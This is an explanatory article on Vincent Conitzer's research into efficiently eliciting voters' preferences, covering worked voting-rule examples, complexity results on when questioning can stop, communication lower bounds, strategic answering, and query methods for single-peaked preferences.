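# Vincent Conitzer's research on preference elicitation and querying voters efficiently

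## Voting rules and the cost of asking voters

Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist. According to his Carnegie Mellon University page, he is a professor there, directs its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, and heads technical AI engagement at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. His research on preference elicitation in voting, which dates back to 2002, examines how to find out what a group would choose without asking every member to rank every option.

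In a textbook ranked election, each voter submits a complete ranking of the options, and a voting rule uses the rankings to pick a winner. Ranking takes little effort with three options but a lot with sixteen budgets or a hundred possible work schedules, and much of what the voters report may not affect the result. How much of this information is needed to determine the winner depends on the rule.

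A candidate is any option being voted on, such as a person, a budget or a plan, and m is the number of candidates. A voter is a person or program whose preferences count, and n is the number of voters. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings.

### Six rules on one profile

Take nine voters and three candidates, a, b and c:

- 4 voters rank a first, then b, then c
- 3 voters rank c first, then b, then a
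- 2 voters rank b first, then c, then a

Plurality counts first places only. Candidate a has four, c has three and b has two, so a wins.

In each round of the single transferable vote (STV), also called instant-runoff voting, the candidate with the fewest top places drops out, and those votes move to the next candidate on each ballot. Here b drops out first. Both of b's voters rank c second, so c overtakes a and wins by 5 to 4.

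The Borda rule assigns points by position. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Candidate b gets 4 points from its two first places and 7 from its seven second places, for a total of 11. Candidates a and c get 8 each, so b wins.

The three rules therefore choose three different winners from the same nine ballots. Five of the nine voters prefer b to a, and six prefer b to c, so b is a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. The plurality winner, a, loses to both b and c by 5 to 4. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks a > b > c, another b > c > a and a third c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

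Three more rules complete the set that Conitzer studied at the start:

| Rule | How it counts | Result on the nine ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 1 point for each head-to-head win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | b wins: b 2, c 0, a −2 |
| Maximin | A candidate's score is its lowest number of supporters in any head-to-head vote | b wins: b 5, a 4, c 3 |
| Approval | Each voter approves or disapproves each candidate; most approvals wins | Depends on where voters draw the line: b wins if all approve their top two, a if all approve only their favourite |

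These rules use different parts of a ballot. Plurality uses only the first choice. STV uses a lower choice only when the candidates ranked above it have been eliminated, and in this example it never uses the second choices of seven voters. Borda uses every position on every ballot. An elicitor, the person or program that decides what to ask next and which voter to ask, may be able to skip questions about the parts a rule will not use.

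### Why ask for less

Conitzer began this work with Tuomas Sandholm when both were at Carnegie Mellon. In their 2002 paper *Vote Elicitation*, they gave three reasons to avoid collecting full ballots. Working out one's own preferences can take a lot of effort, for instance when the voter is a program that has to do a heavy computation to learn how good a plan is. Communicating preferences also takes effort or resources, such as a trip to the polling place or network traffic. Finally, voters lose some privacy with every preference they reveal.

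The effort of working out a ranking is probably the most important cost of asking voters. In *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, Conitzer (2009) noted that a voter must determine a ranking before reporting it, and that this is hardest when nobody tells the voter which questions to think about. Bandwidth has become cheap since 2002, but reading sixteen budget proposals closely enough to rank them still takes people considerable effort.

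In the simplest case, nine voters choose between two candidates, a and b, by majority. Once five of them have given the same answer, the other four cannot change the result, so the elicitor can stop. How many questions this saves depends on the order of asking. On the nine ballots above, b beats a by 5 to 4, so the elicitor has to reach all five of b's supporters. If it asks them first, it needs only five questions. If it asks in random order, it needs a little over eight on average. If seven of the nine preferred b, random order would take 6.25 questions on average.

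An elicitor can ask fewer questions if it knows which voters to ask. Conitzer and Sandholm call the elicitor's prior beliefs about the voters "suspicions". These may come from earlier elections or from knowing a voter's relationship to a candidate. Suspicions only guide the order of the questions, and the elicitor stops only when the answers have settled the winner, so a wrong suspicion leads to extra questions but cannot change who wins.

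### What to ask, and how much to learn

Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two ways of asking voters for their preferences. In coarse elicitation, each voter who is asked gives their whole vote at once, and the elicitor saves effort by not having to ask everyone. In fine elicitation, the elicitor may ask for part of a vote, such as the voter's favourite, then turn to another voter and perhaps come back later.

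They model either kind of questioning plan as a tree. Each branching point specifies a voter and a question, and each branch is a possible answer. The plan is valid if the answers along every path from the root to an end point determine the winner. The trees are a tool for proofs and are impractical to write out. Three candidates allow six rankings, so a plan that asks all nine voters for their full votes has 6⁹ end points, about ten million.

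The definition of fine elicitation allows any question that splits the voter's remaining possible rankings into groups. The authors' own example of a baroque question asks whether a is the voter's favourite or the voter prefers b to c. If each question can be that convoluted, the number of questions is a poor measure of the voter's effort. In his lecture notes *Information and Communication in Voting* (2010), Ulle Endriss of the University of Amsterdam describes fine elicitation more narrowly, as asking voters to rank pairs of candidates, one pair at a time. Conitzer's 2009 paper also allows only comparison queries, which ask a voter which of two candidates they prefer. Each query is easy to understand and has two possible answers, so counting them gives a fair measure of effort.

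The count also depends on what the elicitor wants to know. Conitzer lists three possible goals: the winner, the group's ranking of all the candidates, or each voter's complete ranking. The nine ballots illustrate the difference if we define the winner as the Condorcet winner and assume the elicitor has guessed every ballot correctly and only needs answers that prove it.

- To prove that b wins takes 10 comparisons: five voters who prefer b to a, and five who prefer b to c.
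- To prove the group ranking b, c, a takes 13. The elicitor now also needs five voters who prefer c to a, but some answers do double duty. A voter who prefers b to c and c to a must prefer b to a, so nobody has to ask.
- To prove all nine rankings takes 18, two for each voter.

An elicitor without such lucky guesses will need more questions, up to 27 for the last goal. A group ranking provides a fallback if the winner turns out not to be feasible (here, c). Complete rankings let the elicitor apply any voting rule afterwards. They also show which preferences are common, which Conitzer suggests using to question later voters faster.

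### What a complete ranking costs

The baseline for judging any reduction in queries is the number of comparisons needed to learn one voter's whole ranking. Learning that ranking is a sorting problem in which the voter makes each comparison.

Merge sort is one good method for finding a voter's ranking of the candidates. It splits the candidates into two halves, sorts each half the same way, then merges the two sorted lists by repeatedly asking which of the lists' top remaining candidates the voter prefers and moving that one to the combined list. For 16 candidates, the four rounds of merging take at most 8, 12, 14 and 15 comparisons, or 49 in total, compared with 120 for asking about every pair.

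No method can do much better. Sixteen candidates can be ranked in 16! orders (16 × 15 × 14 and so on down to 1), which is about 21 trillion. Each comparison has two possible answers, so 44 comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁴⁴ orders, about 17.6 trillion, and at least 45 are necessary in the worst case. In *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, Stober and Weiß (2022) proved by exhaustive computer search that no method always finishes in 45. A method from 1959 always finishes in 46, so that is the minimum. Complete rankings of sixteen candidates by nine voters can therefore require 9 × 46 = 414 questions.

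Exact figures like these are hard to obtain, so researchers mostly describe how a cost grows. Sorting m candidates takes on the order of m log m comparisons, where log m is the number of times one can halve m before reaching 1. For 16 candidates, log m is 4 and m log m is 64; for 32 candidates, they are 5 and 160. The phrase "on the order of" ignores constant multiples, so a method that takes half of m log m comparisons and one that takes three times m log m are both on the order of m log m. O(m log m) means that the cost grows no faster than m log m, Ω(m log m) that it grows no slower, and Θ(m log m) that both hold. Sorting is Θ(m log m) because merge sort needs no more than this order of comparisons, and the counting argument shows that no method can need fewer.

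Getting full rankings of m candidates from n voters takes on the order of nm log m comparisons. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2005 that for some rules, including Borda, even finding the winner can require that order of communication. The 2009 paper reduces the number of comparisons per voter to the order of m by assuming that candidates lie on a line and that, on either side of their favorite, voters prefer nearer candidates to farther ones.

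### Hard computations and dishonest answers

Besides asking voters questions, the elicitor has to compute which question to ask next and whether it can stop. Several of the 2002 results show that such a computation is NP-complete.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Conitzer and Sandholm's proofs use a standard example. Given 30 people and a list of 40 permitted teams of three, can one pick ten teams that include everybody? Anyone can check a proposed set of ten teams in a minute, but finding one is harder because there are about 848 million ways to pick ten teams out of 40, and that number grows rapidly as the lists get longer.

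The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-complete, one shows how to rewrite every case of a known NP-complete problem, such as the team problem, as a case of the new one. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that no fast method exists at 96%.

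NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as problems grow. Unless P equals NP, no method can be both always right and always fast. A computer may still quickly handle an election with nine voters and three candidates, and typical large elections may also be easy.

The other difficulty is that voters may not answer truthfully. A procedure is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by answering untruthfully. Majority voting between two candidates is strategy-proof, since voting for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It states that under any voting rule where at least three candidates could win, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless the rule simply follows one fixed voter.

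Two of the nine voters can gain by not voting for their favorite. Under plurality, a wins with four votes, which is the worst outcome for these two, who rank b, c, a. If one of them votes for c instead of b, a and c tie at four votes each. If a coin toss settles ties, that voter has an even chance of their second choice rather than the certainty of their last. If both vote for c, c wins outright.

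To profit from this, the voter has to know or guess that the race is between a and c. When everybody votes at once and in secret, the voter can only guess. An elicitor that asks voters one after another, and stops as soon as it can, may give the voter more information. A voter who knows that eight people have already answered also knows that those eight answers did not settle the election.

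## 2002 to 2005: when asking can stop and how much each rule requires

### Knowing when to stop

An elicitor can stop once no combination of missing votes would change the winner. Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard this is to check, and an extended version of their paper from June 2002 gives the full proofs. They asked whether the voters who have not yet answered could vote so that h, a candidate who looks set to win, loses.

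A computer can quickly determine whether asking can stop under five of the six rules: plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and approval. Under these rules, moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers that candidate's score. A rival x therefore has the best chance of beating h when every missing voter ranks x first and h last, so the elicitor needs to test only that case for each rival.

On the nine ballots, b wins under Borda with 11 points to 8 each for a and c. Suppose the elicitor has eight of these ballots and lacks one of the four that rank a > b > c. Then b has 10 points, c has 8 and a has 6. A ninth ballot with c first and b last would tie c with b at 10, so the elicitor has to ask the ninth voter. The same holds whichever ballot is missing, because some rival could always at least tie b.

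Block votes are not enough for STV, because ranking x first is not always the best way to help x. A voter may help x more by supporting a weak third candidate so that a stronger opponent is eliminated. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, under STV, deciding whether missing votes could still change the winner is NP-complete, even when only one vote is missing. With 20 candidates, that vote could be any of about 2.4 quintillion rankings.

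Their proof starts from John Bartholdi and James Orlin's 1991 result that it is NP-complete to decide whether the last vote in an STV election can make a given candidate c win when all the other votes are known. If such an election has 100 known votes, the proof adds a new candidate h and 100 new voters who rank h first. The old voters rank h last, except for one supporter of c, who ranks h second.

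Counting the missing vote, there are 201 votes, and h is one short of a majority, which is enough to reach the final round. If c drops out before the final, its one supporter's vote passes to h, and h wins. If c reaches the final, all 100 old voters prefer c to h, so the missing vote can give c a 101 to 100 win. The elicitor can therefore stop unless the missing vote can get c to the final, and Bartholdi and Orlin had shown that deciding whether it can is hard.

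This matters less in small elections. With three candidates and two missing voters, there are only 21 combinations of votes to try. But if votes carry different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, the STV check is NP-complete with four or more candidates. An elicitor that cannot tell whether the last ballot matters can simply collect it, which requires effort from only one voter.

The form of the questions can also make it harder to check whether the result could still change. Walsh (2008) showed this in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* for the cup rule, a knockout tournament in which a majority vote decides each match. In Walsh's example, A plays B, the winner plays C, and the winner of that match plays D. When votes are weighted, the check is fast for any number of candidates if the elicitor collects whole votes, but NP-complete for four or more candidates if it collects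 single comparisons.

In the hard cases, several voters have said only that they prefer A to C. C wins the cup only if B beats A and C then beats B. None of these voters can help with both victories, because a ballot with C above B and B above A would put C above A. Each victory needs half of these voters' total weight, so whether C can win depends on whether they can be split into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

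Walsh concluded that it may be better to collect whole votes, though this saves the computer work by giving the voters more. The difficulty with the cup rule disappears if the candidates lie on a line and voters prefer nearer ones, but weighted STV stays hard even then with three or more candidates. Walsh also pointed out that making a rule hard to manipulate conflicts with making it easy to know when to stop, because the elicitor's check is the same computation that a group of voters would need to work out how to defeat h.

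### Choosing whom to ask

An elicitor with good suspicions about how people will vote can ask fewer questions, but it still has to use those suspicions to choose whom to ask. Conitzer and Sandholm studied the best case, in which the elicitor correctly foresees every vote and needs only enough real answers to prove the result to an outsider. The problem is to decide whether k answers can be enough to prove it.

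Plurality is easy. The elicitor first asks the winner's supporters, then cycles through the losing candidates, asking one supporter of each in turn, until the result is certain. On the nine ballots, it asks a's four supporters, then supporters of b, c, b and c. Then a has four votes and the others have two each, so the ninth vote cannot change the result.

For approval, Borda, Copeland and maximin, the problem is NP-complete. The approval proof uses the team problem from the previous section, and a case with four voters is enough to show how. The candidates are w and the numbers 1 to 6, and the voters approve these sets:

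- {w}
- {1, 2, 3, w}
- {4, 5, 6, w}
- {1, 4, 5, w}

Everyone approves w, so w wins. After any three answers, w has three approvals, but as far as the elicitor knows, the fourth voter could approve everybody except w. Three answers therefore prove the result only if no other candidate has more than one approval so far. The first three voters meet this condition. Any other three include two voters who approve the same numbered candidate, who could still tie with w at three. To prove the result with three answers, the elicitor has to find two sets that cover 1 to 6 without overlapping.

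The team problem with 30 people and 40 permitted teams becomes an election with 31 candidates and 62 voters. Thirty-two answers can settle the election if and only if some ten of the teams together include all 30 people.

A real elicitor knows less than this one and may have only probabilities for each vote. Planning its questions under approval voting is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Those problems include all of NP.

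With few candidates, choosing which voters to ask is easy as long as all votes count equally, because voters with identical ballots are interchangeable. In the example with nine ballots, the elicitor can pick zero to four voters with the first kind of ballot, zero to three with the second and zero to two with the third, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 choices to check.

If votes differ in both weight and cost, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates. Suppose five shareholders with 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 shares all favor a and charge a dollar per share to answer. A sixth, with one share, also favors a and answers for free. Proving that a wins takes 16 of the 31 shares, so an elicitor with 15 dollars needs paid shareholders whose holdings add up to exactly 15, such as 8 and 7. Finding them is again the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

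All of these results concern the exact minimum. An elicitor that first asks the voters likely to support the expected winner may ask a few more people than necessary and still save most of the effort.

### What voters can infer from being asked

Conitzer and Sandholm used an example to show that a clever order of questions has a side effect. Three voters, i, j and k, choose among candidates a, b and c by approval voting, with ties broken at random. A truthful voter approves every candidate worth at least ½ to them.

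- Voter i approves only c or only a, with equal probability.
- Voter j approves only c or both b and c, with equal probability.
- Voter k values a at 1, b at ¼ and c at 0, so the truthful answer is to approve only a.

Voter k might gain by approving b as well. This can change the result only if j approves both b and c, which leaves two cases:

| Voter i approves | If k approves only a | If k approves a and b |
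|---|---|---|
| c | c wins, worth 0 to k | b and c tie, worth ⅛ on average |
| a | a wins, worth 1 to k | a and b tie, worth ⅝ on average |

If everybody votes at once, voter k cannot tell the cases apart. A truthful answer is worth ½ to k on average and the false answer is worth ⅜, so k answers truthfully.

Now suppose an elicitor wants to finish as quickly as possible. It should ask i first. If i approves c, the elicitor asks j next, because a second vote for only c would settle the election. If i approves a, it asks k next, because k's vote for a would settle it. It asks the remaining voter only if necessary. When the elicitor reaches k last, k can work out that i approved c and that j approved b and c. Telling the truth is now worth nothing to k, while the false answer is worth ⅛. The false answer gives b an even chance of winning, although two of the three voters really approve c and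 only one approves b.

The elicitor disclosed nobody's vote. Voter k needed to know only the elicitor's plan and how many voters had already answered.

The first remedy, for elicitors that collect whole votes, is to tell voters only that it is their turn. A voter then has nothing to react to and must settle on one vote, as in a simultaneous ballot. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the two situations have the same equilibria, meaning the combinations of strategies in which no voter expects to gain by switching. Voters can still gain from false answers where the voting rule allows it, but the questioning adds no new opportunities to do so.

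Hiding the number of earlier answers from voters is difficult, because they at least know what time it is when they are asked, and the paper leaves open how to do it. A fixed order of i, k, j would solve the problem in the example, because k would always come second and could infer nothing, but it would raise the average number of voters asked from 2.25 to 2.5.

When the elicitor asks for parts of votes, the question itself can reveal information about other voters' answers. In a second example, another voter's answers determine whether a voter is first asked about candidate a or candidate b, and this reveals enough for the voter to benefit from answering falsely. The remedy is "nondivulging" questioning, in which the content of a voter's next question may depend only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other voters' answers may still determine whether the question is asked. If voters learn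 only their own questions and the order of those questions, the equilibria are again those of a simultaneous ballot.

Conitzer and Sandholm warned that this can make questioning less efficient, because the elicitor can no longer fit each question to what it has learned from other voters. But in their second example, always asking that voter about b, then c, then a settles the election in four or five questions, the same as the best unrestricted plan.

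### Counting bits

The 2002 results show which computations are hard for the elicitor, but not how much information voters must give it. Conitzer and Sandholm measured this in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2005). A rule's communication complexity is the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case under the best possible questioning procedure. Naming one of 16 candidates takes 4 bits, and naming one of m takes about log m.

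The rules fall into classes. The last column of this table ignores constant multiples, so only the contrast between the rows matters.

| Order of growth | Rules | Bits per voter with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| n log m | Plurality, plurality with runoff | 8 |
| n(log m)² | STV | 64 |
| nm | Cup, Bucklin | 256 |
| nm log m | Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | 2,048 |

In a cup, each voter sends one bit for each of the m − 1 matches. Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some candidate has a majority. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results in order, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that would create a cycle. For the rules in the bottom row, no procedure needs substantially less communication in the worst case than collecting every complete ranking.

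The authors saw a practical use for such a list. They suggested that when little is at stake, a group might accept a slightly less representative rule that requires much less from voters. Service and Adams (2012), who quote this suggestion in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, preferred to keep the better rule and accept an approximate winner.

STV uses rankings but requires only slightly more communication than plurality. The procedure behind its figure collects answers as the count proceeds. Each voter first names a favorite. When a candidate drops out, the elicitor asks only that candidate's supporters to name their favorite among those who remain. On the nine ballots, b drops out after the first nine answers, and b's two supporters then both choose c, so eleven answers determine the winner. Each first answer takes 2 bits and each later one takes 1, for a total of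 20 bits, compared with 27 for nine complete rankings.

Maudet (2018), in *Communication issues in Collective Decision-Making*, derives the general bound by adding up the answers needed in each round. When j candidates remain, the weakest has at most n/j supporters, because the lowest score cannot exceed the average. After the first n answers, the elicitor therefore needs at most n/m more, then n/(m − 1), and so on down to n/3. No one has to answer again once two candidates are left. The sum 1 + 1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/3 grows like log m, and each answer takes at most about log m bits, so the total is on the order of n(log m)² bits. With 16 candidates, the procedure needs at most 2.9 answers per voter on average, or about 12 bits, while a complete ranking takes 45 bits.

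The procedure is not nondivulging, because voters can tell from the list of remaining candidates which ones have been eliminated. The elicitor could instead ask for the next name on a voter's ranking without saying who is left. Voters might then have to name several eliminated candidates before reaching one still in the race.

### Proving that no procedure can do better

To prove that a voting rule requires at least a certain number of bits, Conitzer and Sandholm had to cover every possible procedure, whereas a single procedure is enough to prove that a certain number suffices. They used fooling sets, a standard tool in communication complexity.

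A fooling set is a collection of profiles that all have the same winner, but in which any two can be mixed, by taking some voters' rankings from one and the rest from the other, to produce a different winner. A correct procedure needs a different sequence of answers for every profile in the set. If two of them led to the same sequence of questions and answers, so would the mixed profile, because each voter's answers depend only on their own ranking and on what has happened so far. The procedure would then name the same winner for the mixed profile, which would be wrong. With B bits there are at most 2ᴮ sequences, so a fooling set of 1,000 profiles means voters must sometimes send at least 10 bits.

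The set for Borda, which Maudet reproduces, consists of profiles in which *a* wins by one point. The voters come in groups of four. Two voters in each group rank *a* first and *b* second, followed by the other candidates in the same chosen order. The other two rank those candidates first, in reverse order, then *b*, and *a* last. All candidates earn equal points within each group, and two extra ballots put *a* ahead.

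If two such profiles differ in some group's chosen order, some candidate c stands higher in the first profile's order than in the second's. Replacing the two voters who use the chosen order in the second profile with their counterparts from the first gives c at least two more points, and c overtakes a. Each group can use any of (m − 2)! orders, so the logarithm of the number of such profiles is on the order of nm log m.

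For STV, the 2005 paper proved only that voters must send at least on the order of n log m bits, which is less than its procedure uses. The gap lasted until May 2026, when de Panafieu, Durand and Lang found a fooling set large enough to close it, in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*. Their smallest illustration has six voters and three candidates, here called x, y and z. In a tie, z drops out before y, and y before x.

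- 2 voters rank x > z > y
- 2 voters rank y > z > x
- 1 voter ranks z > x > y
- 1 voter ranks z > y > x

Each candidate has two first-place votes, so z drops out. One of z's votes goes to x and the other to y, and x wins the resulting 3-to-3 tie. The set contains all 180 profiles that assign these six rankings to the six voters, and x wins in each of them.

If one of the y > z > x voters trades rankings with the z > x > y voter, the result is another profile in the set. Mixing this profile with the original changes the winner. If the first voter takes the new ranking but the second keeps the old one, three voters rank z first and only one ranks y first. Then y is eliminated, that vote passes to z, and z wins by 4 to 2. Telling 180 profiles apart takes at least 8 bits, while the STV procedure uses at most 14 bits with six voters.

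The general construction starts from a profile in which every ranking appears equally often. It keeps the parts of each ranking that the STV count uses and rearranges the rest so that, after any mixing, they help a candidate other than the original winner. The logarithm of the number of profiles grows like half of n(log m)², so the STV procedure is optimal up to a constant factor. Adding a few voters to break ties extends the proof to any tie-breaking rule. The required communication falls to the order of n log m if preferences follow positions along a line.

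De Panafieu and colleagues argue that communication matters more in practice than computation, because voters have to do the communicating while machines do the computing. They recommend building the procedure into online voting platforms. Voters would have to stay connected or come back when prompted. De Panafieu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large political elections but reasonable for small groups.

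The other question the 2005 paper left open is how much communication maximin requires. The paper placed the amount between those for the cup and Borda, and it is at most on the order of nm log m because complete rankings are always enough. Nobody appears to have published a proof of where in that range it lies.

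## 2007 to 2009: fewer questions when candidates lie on a line

The lower bounds that Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 apply when voters may rank the candidates in any order. In practice, many orders are unlikely. For example, a voter whose ideal budget is $300,000 will probably not prefer $900,000 to $400,000. Conitzer worked out how many questions an elicitor can save by relying on such patterns in a 2007 conference paper, which he expanded into the 2009 journal article.

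Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged on a single line so that, on each side of their favorite, every voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones. The line might represent budget sizes, places along a road or political positions from left to right. The definition doesn't restrict how a voter compares candidates on opposite sides of the favorite, so someone whose favorite budget is $300,000 may prefer $200,000 to $400,000 or the reverse.

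Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give an equivalent test in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. No voter may rank the middle candidate of any three last. The nine ballots pass on the line a, b, c because nobody ranks b last.

### What the line guarantees

Majorities cannot form a cycle when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose x, y and z lie on the line in that order, and majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two majorities have at least one voter in common, so some voter prefers both z to x and x to y. That voter ranks y last, which single-peaked preferences do not allow because y lies between x and z. A cycle in the other direction is impossible for the same reason.

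With an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner. It is the favorite of the middle voter when the voters are ordered by the position of their favorites. On the nine ballots, the favorites in order are a, a, a, a, b, b, c, c, c, so the winner is b, the fifth. It beats a because the middle voter and everyone to the right prefer b, and it beats c because the middle voter and everyone to the left prefer b. Each of these groups has five voters, a majority.

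Choosing the median favorite is also strategy-proof. A supporter of a cannot move the result toward a by lying, because that vote already counts on a's side. Claiming to favor c could only leave the median where it is or push it further from a. So, unlike in the 2002 example, a voter gains nothing by working out what the others have answered, as long as the others answer truthfully.

The protection depends on the voting rule as well as the preferences. STV elects c on these nine ballots, but if two of a's four supporters ranked b first, b would win, and they prefer b to c.

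### When the elicitor knows the line

To find a voter's favorite among 16 candidates on a known line, the elicitor first asks the voter to compare the eighth and ninth. If the voter prefers the ninth, their favorite must be among the ninth through sixteenth. Each further question halves the range again, so four questions are enough. With m candidates, the search takes log₂ m questions, rounded up.

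If the goal is only to find the winner, the elicitor can stop there. With nine voters and 16 candidates, this takes 36 questions, compared with up to 414 for complete rankings when the candidates don't lie on a line. Dey and Misra (2016), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, proved that any method that finishes with each voter before turning to the next needs at least on the order of n log m questions.

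To get the complete ranking, the elicitor works outward from the favorite. The voter's second choice must be one of the favorite's two neighbors, and one question determines which. The third choice must be one of the two candidates next to the pair already ranked, and so on. When the search reaches one end of the line, the order of the remaining candidates follows without further questions. Finding the complete ranking this way takes at most m − 2 + log m questions, with the logarithm rounded up, or 18 for 16 candidates.

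The elicitor finds all the rankings on the nine ballots with 17 questions. It first asks each voter to compare b and c. The three who prefer c must rank c > b > a, so it asks them nothing more. The four supporters of a need two questions each in total, and the two supporters of b need three. Without the line, even an elicitor that had guessed every ballot correctly needed 18 questions to prove them.

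Elkind and colleagues count 2ᵐ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings of m candidates on a given line. For 16 candidates, that is 32,768 rankings, compared with 21 trillion when any ranking is allowed. Telling 32,768 rankings apart takes at least 15 yes-or-no questions in the worst case, so there is little room to reduce the number of questions further.

### Using another voter's ranking

The elicitor may not know the candidates' order on the line. Conitzer also points out that voters may object if the organizers specify an order, because voters may see it as an attempt to influence the result. Without a known order, the first voter's ranking could be anything, so the elicitor has to find it by sorting the candidates in the usual way. Conitzer showed that a single known ranking can replace the line for every later voter.

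His example has six candidates, who lie on the line in the order e, c, b, f, a, d. The elicitor does not know this order, only that an earlier voter ranked the candidates a > d > f > b > c > e. It has to discover a new voter's ranking, which is c > e > b > f > a > d.

1. The elicitor goes through the candidates one at a time, keeping the best so far, and finds the favorite, c, after five questions.
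2. The earlier voter ranked d, f and b above c. The elicitor asks whether the new voter prefers each of them to a, the earlier voter's favorite. The answer is yes for f and b, so they must lie between a and c. The two voters look at this stretch of the line from opposite ends and must rank it in opposite orders, which gives c > b > f > a.
3. The elicitor adds the remaining candidates, d and e, in the earlier voter's order. It compares d with a, currently last, and puts d below a. It then compares e with d, and the voter prefers e. The earlier voter had preferred d, and this disagreement shows that e and d lie on opposite sides of c.
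4. To place e, the elicitor starts near the top. The voter prefers e to b, so e goes between c and b, which completes the ranking.

This takes 11 questions, although two of them repeat earlier comparisons if the elicitor goes through the candidates alphabetically in the first step.

Once the elicitor has inserted a candidate using the search in step 4, every candidate it adds later must rank below that one. Each search can therefore start where the last one ended, and all the searches together take at most m − 1 questions. The whole method takes at most 4m − 6 questions.

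The elicitor could try to infer the candidates' order along the line as more rankings come in, but it may never succeed. A single ranking of 16 candidates is consistent with 32,768 different orders, and if every voter gives the same ranking, the later rankings rule out none of them.

### When the elicitor knows numerical positions

Conitzer's fastest method requires the stronger assumption that each candidate and voter has a numerical position and that voters rank the candidates purely by distance from their own position. He calls such preferences cardinally single-peaked.

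If his example's positions are budgets in millions of dollars, the five options are e at $20,000, c at $420,000, a at $460,000, d at $780,000 and b at $920,000. The voter's ideal, unknown to the elicitor, is $520,000. A voter who prefers b to e must have an ideal above the midpoint between them, $470,000. Every comparison similarly places the voter on one side of a midpoint, and the elicitor can run a binary search over the ten midpoints:

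- The voter prefers b to e, so the ideal is above $470,000.
- The voter prefers a to d, so the ideal is below $620,000.
- The voter prefers c to d, so the ideal is below $600,000.

No other midpoint lies between $470,000 and $600,000, so everyone with an ideal in that range has the same ranking, a > c > d > b > e, and three questions are enough. With 16 candidates there are 120 midpoints, which divide the line into 121 ranges, so at most 121 rankings are possible. For m candidates, the number of questions is at most twice log m, with the logarithm rounded up.

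| Method | What the elicitor knows | Most questions per voter, 16 candidates | Most questions per voter, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Nothing | 46 | At least 8,530 |
| Earlier ranking | One other voter's ranking | 58 | 3,994 |
| Outward search | The order on the line | 18 | 1,008 |
| Midpoint search | Numerical positions | 8 | 20 |

Using an earlier ranking has a better guarantee than merge sort only when there are at least 26 candidates. Conitzer found that the method needs about 3m questions on average for m candidates, but that is still 48 questions for 16 candidates. Its advantage is therefore mostly theoretical for human voters, who will rarely agree to compare dozens of options. It could matter more for software agents choosing among thousands of plans.

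The midpoint search saves the most questions, but its assumption that voters rank candidates by distance is also the easiest to violate. A voter may want a budget as large as possible up to $500,000, because anything more would take money from another project. That voter ranks $500,000 first, then every smaller amount down to zero, and then $501,000. This ranking is single-peaked but does not follow distance.

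Sometimes no choice of positions can fit a group of voters. In another of Conitzer's examples, three voters rank four candidates a > b > c > d, b > c > d > a and c > b > a > d, all of which are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d. The second voter prefers d to a and the third prefers a to d, so the second must stand further toward d than the third. But the second prefers b to c and the third prefers c to b, so the second must also stand further toward a, which is impossible.

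### Simulations and limits

Conitzer tested the methods on random votes, averaging five runs for each number of candidates. With up to 100,000 candidates, the outward search needed the fewest questions, followed by the method that uses an earlier ranking, and both clearly beat merge sort. For m = 100,000 candidates, 3m is 300,000 questions, while merge sort can take almost 1.6 million. In a separate test with up to 1,000 candidates, the midpoint search clearly beat the outward search. Conitzer generated all the votes to fit the assumptions, so the tests measure how many questions the methods save when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

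He also proved that an elicitor cannot match the midpoint search by learning numerical positions along the way. In his proof, the candidates come in pairs, one about 10 units to the left of the center and one about 10 to the right, then a pair at about 20, and so on. All voters are near the center, so they all prefer the pair at 10 to the pair at 20, but the order within each pair depends on small differences in position that the elicitor does not know. The elicitor learns nothing about one pair from answers about another, and in the worst case cannot infer the next voter's answers from those of the previous one.

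Learning all the rankings then takes at least nm/2 questions in the worst case. Finding only the group's ranking takes at least (n + 1)m/4, because a majority of voters must answer a question about each of the m/2 pairs. For nine voters and 1,000 candidates, these minimums are 4,500 and 2,500. The midpoint search with known positions needs at most 180 questions to learn all nine rankings.

### Voters who do not fit the line

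Conitzer handles occasional exceptions by checking each result. After finding a ranking by the outward search, the elicitor asks the voter to compare the first-ranked candidate with the second, the second with the third, and so on. If every answer agrees with the ranking, the ranking is correct. Otherwise the elicitor sorts the candidates without using the line.

For 16 candidates, the search and the check take up to 33 questions, and if the check fails, sorting takes up to 46 more. By these maximum figures, the approach beats plain sorting only if fewer than about 28% of voters fail the check. With 1,000 candidates, the threshold rises to about 76%. The check also cancels the main benefit of numerical positions, since it takes m − 1 questions no matter how few the elicitor needed to find the ranking.

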